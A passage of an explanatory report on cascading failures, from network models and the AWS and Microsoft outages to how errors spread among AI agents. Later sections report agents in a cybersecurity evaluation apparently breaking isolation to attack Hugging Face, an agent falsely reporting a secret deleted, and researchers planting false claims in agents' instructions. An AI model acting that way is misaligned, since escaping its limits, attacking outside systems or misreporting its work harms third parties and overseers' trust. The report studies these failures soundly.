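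*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) treats the idea that grids drive themselves to the threshold as a conjecture and says it is unclear how this would happen. Dobson and colleagues themselves mention a rival explanation by Stubna and Fowler, in which engineers place a limited number of barriers where they are most useful. This explanation also produces a power law and can fit the North American records. The records are therefore good evidence that large blackouts deserve attention, but weaker evidence that grids operate at a threshold.

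### Who is connected to whom

The branching process treats all failures alike, although an error in a widely read report will usually spread further than one in a private note. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how errors spread among AI agents that read one another's messages, taking into account how the agents are connected. The same mathematics also applies to people who copy figures from one another's reports.

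Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that member *i* holds a certain error. In each round a member drops the error with probability *δ*, the recovery rate. Each source that holds the error passes it on with probability *β*. While the error is rare, the chance of receiving it from two sources at once is negligible, so the new value of *s*ᵢ is approximately

(1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + *β* × (the sum of *s*ⱼ over all of *i*'s sources).

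A table of ones and zeros, the connection matrix, records who reads whom. Multiplying a list of the members' values by this matrix replaces each value with the sum of that member's sources. For some lists, this multiplies every value by the same factor, which is called an eigenvalue. If *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue, the error eventually grows in each round by a factor of about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*. This exceeds 1 when

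*βρ* > *δ*.

Suppose that in each round, five colleagues each have a 10% chance of copying an error from a given source and a 30% chance of correcting one they hold. If everyone reads everyone else, we can assign each person the value 1. The values of each person's sources then add up to 4, so *ρ* is 4. If four of them exchange reports only with the fifth, we can assign the fifth person the value 2 and the others 1. The values of the fifth person's sources then add up to 4, and each of the others has one source with the value 2. Each total is twice that person's own value, so *ρ* is 2.

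| Who reads whom | Largest eigenvalue | Factor per round | Condition for growth met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone else | 4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Four people exchange reports with a fifth | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| Each reads one other, in a ring | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Each reads the previous one, in a chain | 0 | 0.7 | No |

The first group could stop the growth by correcting more than 40% of errors, or by having fewer people read each report. The condition describes the average outcome, so in a group this small an error may also die out by luck.

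An error can spread widely even when the condition for growth fails, as the one-way chain shows. No report returns to an earlier member, so the chain's largest eigenvalue is zero and the condition fails however easily people copy errors. But if everyone copies the previous person's figures without checking, an error by the first person will reach all the others. Even if each person has one chance to copy the error and does so 90% of the time, it reaches the fifth person 66% of the time and affects 4.1 people on average.

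The eigenvalue is zero in any network without a closed path, even if a fault spreads widely. For example, a head office might send a faulty spreadsheet to ten regions, each of which sends it to ten branches. The fault is then in 111 offices, but the eigenvalue is zero because no office sends the spreadsheet back up the chain. The eigenvalue shows only whether an error can keep circulating among people who reuse one another's work. An analyst has to follow the paths to find out how far the error can travel before it stops.

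### When the survivors take over the load

Copied errors can spread without weakening the rest of the system, but when a line in a power grid fails, the remaining lines have to carry its load. Suppose four lines each have a capacity of 100 and carry 70. If one fails, the other three carry about 93 each and stay up. If a second fails, the last two would have to carry 140 each, so both fail. The gain rose during the cascade, which would have been hard to predict from the harmless first failure.

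*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models how a failure spreads through a network. Every pair of nodes (the connected parts) exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + *α*) times its initial load, so *α* measures the spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

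How far a failure spread depended heavily on which node failed first. In artificial networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had far more connections than the rest, losing a random node usually did little damage. With 20% spare capacity, removing one of the busiest nodes disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even 100% spare capacity did not fully protect these networks. Networks in which every node had three links did not suffer such cascades, even with only 5% spare capacity.

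A system like this can survive years of random breakdowns and still be in danger from the loss of one particular node. Adding the same percentage of capacity everywhere may be a poor remedy if most of the danger comes from a few busy nodes. Motter and Lai's model leaves out changes in demand, such as the extra traffic when users repeat failed requests.

### When one failed neighbour is not enough

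Some parts fail only when enough of their neighbours have failed. A bank may survive the default of one borrower but not of a quarter of its borrowers. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied such a rule, in which each member of a network changes state once a certain share of its neighbours has.

If the share is 25%, a member with four neighbours will fail when one of them does, but a member with five will fail only after two have. Watts calls members that a single failed neighbour can bring down "vulnerable". A small fault can spread widely only if the vulnerable members form a connected cluster across much of the network. Let *f*ₖ be the share of members with *k* neighbours, *v*ₖ the probability that such a member is vulnerable, and *z* the average number of neighbours. Someone who follows a random link reaches a member with *k* neighbours with probability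 *kf*ₖ/*z*. If it is vulnerable, it can pass the failure to *k* − 1 others. Large cascades become possible when

Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*f*ₖ*v*ₖ/*z* > 1,

which is the branching threshold again.

If every member has four neighbours and a 25% threshold, the sum is 3, so a single failure can spread. If every member has five neighbours, the sum is zero and the first failure does not spread. Extra connections can therefore protect this kind of system, because one failed neighbour may no longer be enough to make a member fail. In the copying model they only help an error to spread, because one bad source is enough.

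A network with too few or too many connections can't have large cascades. Whitney explains in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that at the lower limit the network splits into separate pieces, and at the upper limit most members have too many stable neighbours to fail. Watts found that cascades near the lower limit come in all sizes. Near the upper limit, most faults barely spread, but a rare one spreads through nearly the whole network. This second pattern is harder to anticipate because there are few medium-sized failures to learn from.

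### When two networks need each other

Power stations rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, preprint 2009, published 2010) models such systems by pairing each node of one network with a node of another. The Italian blackout of 2003 inspired the model, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. When some power stations fail, the computers paired with them fail too. This cuts off other computers, and the power stations paired with those then fail. This is positive feedback, because the damage returns to the network where it began.

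Dependence between networks can make them collapse sooner and more abruptly. A single network with random connections and an average of four links per node keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and the cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse once the initial loss exceeds about 39%. Just below that threshold about 31% of the nodes still work, and just above it almost none do. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) points out that, at the threshold, each failing node still causes one other to fail on average when the cascade begins. An average near one therefore does not guarantee a gradual decline.

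Well-connected nodes protect a single network against random failures, but this advantage can disappear when two networks depend on each other. A node with many links in one network may depend on a node with only one link in the other, and fail when that link breaks. If a few nodes have many links while the average stays the same, more of the others must have few, which makes such weak partners more common.

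### Where the models mislead

Electric current divides among all available routes according to Kirchhoff's laws, so the loss of one line can overload another far away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared measures based on the network's shape with blackout sizes from a simulation of power flows.

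The measures followed similar trends on average, but often differed in individual cases. The correlation between lost connections to generators and the size of the blackout was only 0.48, and many disturbances that cut fewer than 10% of these connections still caused very large blackouts. The measures also gave different results for which nodes most needed protection. In the power-flow simulation, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. An earlier model based on the network's shape had suggested that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be worse, and had attracted government and press attention.

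Hines and colleagues did not test the models of Motter and Lai or Buldyrev directly, and their simulation also simplifies the physics. Their results support Motter and Lai's general point that the busiest nodes deserve protection. They give much less support to a shortest-path model's prediction of how much of a particular grid would fail, such as Motter and Lai's estimate that losing one node could break up more than half of the western US grid.

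Buldyrev's model of paired networks simplifies in a different way, by having each node fail as soon as its partner does. A real telephone exchange may have batteries, and a power station may be able to run for a time without its data link. If they can keep running for an hour, that may be enough time for a crew to restore the connection, which stops the feedback.

People can also change the gain during a cascade, for example by reducing the load, as the FAA did in the November ground stop. Models with fixed rules leave out these decisions, so they may overestimate the damage when operators can see what is happening and have time to act, and underestimate it when operators misread the fault and add load to the parts still working.

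## Why can a system stay down after the original fault is repaired?

Repairing the part that failed first usually brings a system back, but not if the failure has created so much extra work that the system can't catch up. At 2:25 am Pacific time on 20 October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, corrected the fault behind a large outage, but the outage lasted until 2:20 pm.

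A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Nathan Bronson and colleagues described the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on outages at Facebook. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a short network fault, overloads the system. A feedback loop then keeps it overloaded by creating extra work or wasting capacity. The system recovers only after a strong intervention, typically a deep cut in its load or a restart. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause, because removing one trigger leaves the system open to others.

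Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### How retries keep a server overloaded

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 800. Their software waits two seconds for an answer, then gives up and sends the request once more. The server takes requests in order of arrival and cannot detect which ones the customers have abandoned.

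Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800, and customers retry if they get no answer within two seconds. If the server stops for two seconds, nobody waits longer than that, and it soon clears the backlog. If it stops for five, 1,600 requests arrive in the first two seconds, and retries then double the rate to 1,600 a second, so 6,400 requests are waiting when the server starts again. A new request has to wait 6.4 seconds, by which time its sender has given up. The server is now working at full speed on requests that nobody is waiting for, while customers keep retrying and the queue grows by 600 a second.

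If customers retry *r* times per request on average, 800(1 + *r*) requests arrive each second. The queue shrinks only if

800(1 + *r*) < 1,000, which means *r* < 0.25.

Answers arrive in time again once the queue falls below 2,000. The table shows how long that takes from a queue of 6,400.

| Retries per request | Arrivals per second | Change in queue per second | Time until answers are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
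| 0 | 800 | −200 | 22 seconds |
| 0.1 | 880 | −120 | 37 seconds |
| 0.2 | 960 | −40 | 110 seconds |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0 | Never |
| 1 | 1,600 | +600 | Never |

Once the queue is short, customers stop giving up, and the operator can safely allow retries again. The same server with the same demand can therefore run normally or stay stuck, depending on what happened earlier. Its recovery from short stops is poor evidence that it would recover from a longer one.

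With one retry per request, arrivals can reach twice the demand, so this server will recover from any stop if demand is below 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. Bronson and colleagues call this state vulnerable. They observe that many companies choose to run their systems in this state because avoiding it would leave much of their equipment idle.

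Real services have many interacting queues, so engineers usually can't find the threshold with simple algebra. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has such stuck states. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and imitation services to estimate when a service is vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on one simple example.

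### Evidence from public incident reports

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched published incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. It attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure. Some triggers added load and others removed capacity, and the feedback loops that sustained the failures did the same. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures. Companies choose which incidents to describe in public and in how much detail, so the survey shows that the problem is widespread but can't show what share of all outages it causes.

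In a typical AWS case, on 20 September 2015, an internal service that gave storage servers lists of the data they held became overloaded after a brief network disruption, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015). Websites including Netflix and Airbnb had trouble for six to eight hours.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage ten years later began in the same database service, DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans that specify which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

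Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow to apply an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia, a faster Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster Enactor, which was then clearing out old plans, deleted the plan the slow one had just installed. This emptied the address record at 11:48 pm and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

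Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 am and had restored all the records by 2:25 am. By then, a second problem had developed in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 manager program holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 pm. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

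When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many physical machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Customer retries create the same kind of loop.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am, three hours after the database was repaired, every machine had a lease.

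The remaining delays began with a backlog of postponed updates in the service that sends network settings to new servers. The backlog took until 10:36 am to clear. In the meantime, some new servers went into use before their connections worked, and automated health checks on them alternated between failing and passing. This overloaded the checking system, and its delays triggered the automatic removal of working capacity. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic response. AWS does not report that the removals caused more failed checks, so this may have been a cascade without a feedback loop.

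### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes how an overload disrupted the Exchange Online email service and many other products on 12 November 2026. The gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange had a hidden Windows defect that made them unresponsive under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: some servers were out of use for maintenance, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its peak.

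Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, said nearly 14% of capacity was missing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). That left each remaining server with about 16% more work. As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their requests to others, which then hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure only to North America. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem stopped them.

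The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). When servers came back online, they immediately received the backlog of requests, and some became unresponsive again, according to Lamanna's account in Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). Microsoft's usual rollback tools helped little because the defect had been in place since July. Engineers took groups of servers offline, sometimes more than half of a region's servers at once, and installed a corrected version before returning traffic to them.

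Microsoft's outage is a less clear case of metastable failure than Amazon's. The servers that collapsed again may still have had the defect, so Microsoft's accounts don't show whether repaired servers would have collapsed too. Microsoft evidently took that possibility seriously, because it said in a statement reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Microsoft Outage*, that it had restored services gradually "given the scale of demand". Microsoft also denied in the statement that AI agents had any part in the outage.

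### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, compares cascading failures to a broken traffic light that backs up cars until a whole district is gridlocked (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). San Francisco had a real example on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of the city.

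Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, explained in a blog post a few days later why some of its cars had stood still. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human helper to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout produced a burst of requests that created a backlog, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

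Waymo did not say how many helpers it had or how long the cars waited, but even a modest burst of requests can cause long delays. If 20 helpers each take 15 seconds per reply, they can answer 80 requests a minute. If 200 cars send requests at once, the last will wait two and a half minutes for a reply.

A stationary taxi may also hold up others, which then need help. That would create a feedback loop, but Waymo's account doesn't show that this happened. The traffic lights stayed dark for hours, so new requests would have kept coming even without a loop. Waymo still responded much as Amazon did. It paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations.

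### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can stop a retry loop by limiting retries. In the worked example, if customers' software may retry at most 10% of requests, arrivals can't exceed 880 a second and the queue always shrinks. But the limit means that in an ordinary brief fault, some people will see an error that a second attempt would have avoided.

A limit on retries has to cover every layer of software. According to a column in ACM Queue, timeouts and retries in interdependent services can lead to cascading delays and failures. If each of three layers makes up to three attempts, one click can produce 27 requests at the bottom.

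Persistent retries can also be valuable. During the outage, Microsoft had Exchange Online keep retrying messages for 48 hours instead of 24, and El Cronista reports that the company found no permanently lost business messages. Email can wait for a day, so retrying at long intervals does little harm.

A randomised delay prevents customers whose requests failed together from retrying together, but it doesn't reduce the number of retries. In the worked example, one retry after a random delay averaging 30 seconds would still leave the server stuck after a five-second stop, because the retries would arrive before it had cleared enough of its queue. A delay averaging five minutes would give it enough time, but few people will wait that long for a web page.

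A server can also refuse excess load. If it turns requests away whenever 500 are waiting, it can answer those it accepts within about half a second. If refusing a request takes almost no processing, the server can give 1,000 useful answers a second, which is more than the original demand. The FAA's ground stop in November 2026 was a similar refusal. Somebody has to decide whose work to refuse, though. During its outage, AWS held back background jobs on one service to favour requests that needed an immediate reply. It now plans to limit incoming work in part of EC2 based on queue length.

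Spare capacity protects against many triggers without refusing anyone, but it is expensive. The server in the example would need to handle more than 1,600 requests a second, twice its normal demand, to recover from any stop with one retry per request. Spare capacity can also be used up without anyone noticing. Microsoft's gateways had enough to cope with the missing 14% until Teams traffic and the defect consumed it.

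Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how it redistributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Smaller zones limit how far an overload can spread, but they make it harder for a busy zone to use a quiet one's spare capacity. Most of these remedies address loops engineers already know about. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* describes protection against unknown loops as an open problem.

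### Should AI agents carry out the repairs?

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes that AI agents should be the first to respond when an online service fails. They would investigate, fix what they could and call a person only for new kinds of problems. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein expects agents to fix many problems successfully, but he worries about an incident too complex for them, in which their attempted repairs make things worse before anyone calls for help (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' actions, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

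An agent that diagnosed either the DNS fault or the lease backlog sooner could have shortened the outage considerably. AWS took 50 minutes to identify the DNS fault, and leases were expiring throughout. Once DynamoDB was working again, engineers took almost two more hours to begin the restarts that ended the lease backlog. If an agent had restored the database before many leases expired, the backlog might never have become large enough to sustain itself.

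But ordinary automation had already made both outages worse. Microsoft's traffic system moved requests away from failed servers, and AWS's health checks removed servers that seemed to be failing. These responses work well when one server fails but badly when many fail together. Amazon's data-warehouse service, Redshift, also tried to replace machines automatically while EC2 could not supply new ones, and AWS did not restore the last affected clusters until 4:05 am on 21 October. Unlike a fixed rule, an AI agent might recognise that the usual repair was harmful, but it might also carry out the wrong repair more persistently and in more places.

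Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will, because on open-ended tasks newer agents were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. A metastable failure is a particularly hard case, because the system may be in a state that nobody has tested and the effective response may be to turn customers away.

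Hochstein's own evidence is less direct. He cites the OpenAI agents whose unexpected methods led to security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Those incidents show that agents may pursue a goal in ways a human colleague would not, but the agents were not repairing a service. He gives no example of a repair agent making an outage worse. His prediction is plausible because simpler automation has caused this kind of harm, though nobody can yet say how often agents would cause it or how many other outages they would shorten.

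An organisation could let agents investigate freely but limit their repairs, for example by capping how many servers they may restart in an hour and giving engineers a separate way to shut the agents off. AWS is adding a similar cap for load balancers, which share traffic among servers, to limit how much capacity they may remove when health checks fail. Such a cap will sometimes delay a correct repair. Requiring a person to approve every step would be safer in a small incident. In a large one, many agents might ask the same few engineers for approval at once, and the repairs would queue as Waymo's cars did.

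## What happens when AI agents rely on one another's work?

An AI agent that repairs a server may start from a diagnosis written by another agent. In a multi-agent system, several agents use one another's outputs, and each often does one part of a job, such as research, programming or review. This can improve the result if one agent catches another's mistakes. It can also spread a mistake through the group, because an agent reading another's output may not be able to tell a guess from a checked fact.

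Suppose a research agent reports that a drug trial had 400 patients when it had 40. A second agent reads the report, accepts the figure, uses it to calculate how common a side effect is, and repeats it in a summary. A third agent, asked to check the summary, finds the same figure in both documents and approves the summary, even though its figure came from the report.

Agreement is valuable only if the sources are independent. Suppose each agent gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If three agents work separately and agree, the chance that they are right is

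0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%.

Suppose three AI agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all three give the same answer to one. If their errors are independent, the chance that this answer is wrong is about 1.5%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 20%, and someone who counts the answers as three separate votes will underestimate the risk.

An error is transmitted when one agent adopts it from another. It is amplified if it reaches more agents, or does more damage, as the work goes on. It becomes lasting false agreement if most of the group keeps relying on it over several rounds despite chances to drop it. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

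### A false claim in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues derived a threshold for the growth of errors and tested how a false claim spreads in six frameworks, or software packages for organising agents into teams. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent directed the others. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer.

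The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the notice's claim if its output repeated or depended on it, but not if the output rejected it. For example, a program that loads data from the address in the notice depends on the claim without mentioning it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it. When all agents read the same conversation, the claim spread to nearly all of them within three steps.

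In teams with a central agent, a claim spread much more widely when it started with that agent. It reached 100% adoption in both LangGraph and CrewAI, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with an ordinary worker.

The evidence for lasting agreement is weaker. In another test, the researchers introduced a correction at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted how many rounds of work the error had already affected. The averages were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. A later correction has more work to undo, but the count stops when the correction arrives, so it can't show whether agents resist being corrected.

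Xie and colleagues ran a separate test to estimate rates of spread, using five agents, five rounds and 20 trials per arrangement. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and recorded which outputs contained it. They then looked for the rates of passing the codeword on (*β*) and dropping it (*δ*) that best reproduced the results.

| Arrangement | Passing on (*β*) | Dropping (*δ*) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
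|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone else | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword can spread widely even in an arrangement with a low *β*. When everyone reads everyone else, each agent has four sources. If all four hold the codeword, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − (1 − 0.37)⁴, or about 84% per round. In the one-way chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents even though the chain doesn't meet the threshold for growth.

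The values of *δ* are weak evidence of how well agents correct mistakes, because a random codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent has no factual reason to reject it.

When the researchers fitted the same equations to runs with false claims, the equations were typically off by about 17 percentage points. The value of *β* was 0.99 in LangChain and 0.59 in MetaGPT, although both are chains. An operator can't predict how fast an error will spread from a diagram of which agents read which others' output alone.

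### What a planted error can show

Planting an error lets researchers trace a known claim from a known starting point, which would be very hard if they waited for agents to make mistakes. Such experiments provide good evidence about the routes an error can take and which positions are most dangerous. They don't measure how often agents make errors, and they may give a poor estimate of how many errors agents would catch.

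The outdated notice had an unusual advantage because it was part of an agent's instructions, which its operator wants it to follow. Xie and colleagues also sent false claims as ordinary messages, and these rarely affected the final result when worded plainly. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where 47% of final results contained the error. When the wording made the claims seem authoritative or urgent, they affected 77% to 100% of final results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

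These tests used different tasks from the first one and counted final results instead of agents, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure the effect of authority. The gap does show that agents don't pass on everything they read, and that the 89–100% spread in the first test doesn't apply to errors in general.

Errors that arise naturally could spread less than planted ones, because they don't usually come with an operator's authority. They could also spread more, because a planted claim may conflict with what the agents' model learned in training, while a mistake the model made itself may look right to another copy of it. Different models can also make the same errors.

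### Chains that reduce errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or lack support) that the models made themselves, and found that these usually became less common along a chain of agents. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten subjects ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored these by comparing them with reference facts and asking a language model to judge them.

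In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, on a scale where 0 is best. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

What happened to individual claims helps explain how both scores could fall. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35% of claims and made 19% less wrong, while 21% were errors that survived and 7% were errors that got worse. Agents also deleted 11% of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been true, so an answer can contain fewer unsupported statements partly because it contains fewer claims overall.

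The main runs can't separate the benefit of a second opinion from the benefit of a different model, because GPT-5.3 appears to have always come first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The paper's average score for LLaMA equals the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places, as expected if LLaMA wrote all the final answers and no others. LLaMA's low score may be due to the model, its place in the chain or both.

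A further comparison, which tried all six orders of the three models, gives better evidence. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last. Because the same model answered in both positions, reading two earlier answers probably did help, lowering the score by about a fifth. Accuracy stayed at about 0.79.

Jamshidi and colleagues also describe tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but they give no separate results for these, so their work doesn't show whether errors keep declining in longer chains. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, scoring 0.80 or 0.815 depending on the table. For some questions, access to a good source may improve accuracy more than adding two agents.

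### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinator divided the work and reviewed the results. The other two let agents talk to one another, one with a coordinator and one without. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task collection, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent.

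"Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" reports that independent teams of agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. Single agents failed 53% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would fail only about 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The same problem would arise even if failures were rare. If *n* agents each fail independently with probability *p*, and any one failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is never more than *np*, so the team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the same limit. Kim's teams had no more than four agents.

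The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, rather than how often teams failed. The researchers inferred this from the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in records of each run. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as many as single agents. Kim and colleagues found no significant relation between their token-based figure and success after accounting for other features of the teams.

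Independent agents also never read one another's work, so errors passing between them can't explain their poor results. The comparison still shows what happens when nobody checks the answers against one another.

Whether a team helped depended largely on the task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. Teams without a coordinator also did well, and even agents working independently scored 57% higher than a single agent. Much of the gain therefore probably came from dividing the work, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news.

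In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 0.568, compared with 0.282 for agents with a coordinator and 0.170 for independent agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps, so there was little need to divide the job, but teams spent part of their budget doing so.

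Across all six task collections, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may need less help or coordinate better.

### Why the studies disagree

An agent can correct an error only if it has some way to recognize it. The models in Jamshidi's chains had probably learned a lot about photosynthesis in training, and each was supposed to improve on the previous answer. An agent in Xie's first test had no obvious way to tell whether a notice about a company's data source was out of date. Chains may therefore be much better at removing errors about common knowledge than errors about local facts, such as which server is down or which customer has paid.

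Jamshidi's chains mixed three models from different companies, so a later agent might have information that an earlier one lacked. Kim's teams each used a single model, which gave them less protection against that model's mistakes.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same piece of work. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and the next agent deletes three of the false ones. The share of false claims falls from 40% to 14%, which Jamshidi's method would count as an improvement. But if the remaining false claim is the dose of a drug, Xie's method is more useful for a patient, because it would count that error as adopted by the next agent.

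### A conversation that ran for nine days

Experiments with fixed tasks usually end before agents can enter a long-running loop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents continuously in a laboratory and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run programs on their own virtual machines.

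One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply whenever the other posted a message and add a follow-up question. Their conversation ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents later designed rules for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a recurring task to check for new messages from Ash.

This was a feedback loop with a gain of about one. Each message led to roughly one reply, so the conversation lasted a long time without escalating. It was small, at fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, but the agents' owner had to pay for it without having asked for it. It was not a metastable failure, because the instruction that started the exchange remained in force.

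Other attempts to start a loop turned out differently. In one, Ash checked for file changes, found nothing new, and stopped after about three minutes. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself but resolved the confusion in about six minutes. Ash had correctly identified the problem but did not step in.

People can easily misdiagnose a loop. In an earlier incident, the agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, so their owner shut one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages, and the exchange would probably have stopped without those prompts.

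The study also includes a mistake that apparently spread by itself. A researcher had persuaded Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. It then posted about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, an agent outside the laboratory had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting the password without permission. That agent had probably relied on Ash's post, so it repeated the false claim that the password was gone and added an accusation of theft.

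Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The software was also at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, which may have prevented some loops. The nine-day conversation shows that agents can keep each other busy for a long time when told to, but not that they often do so unprompted.

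### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a much larger group of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

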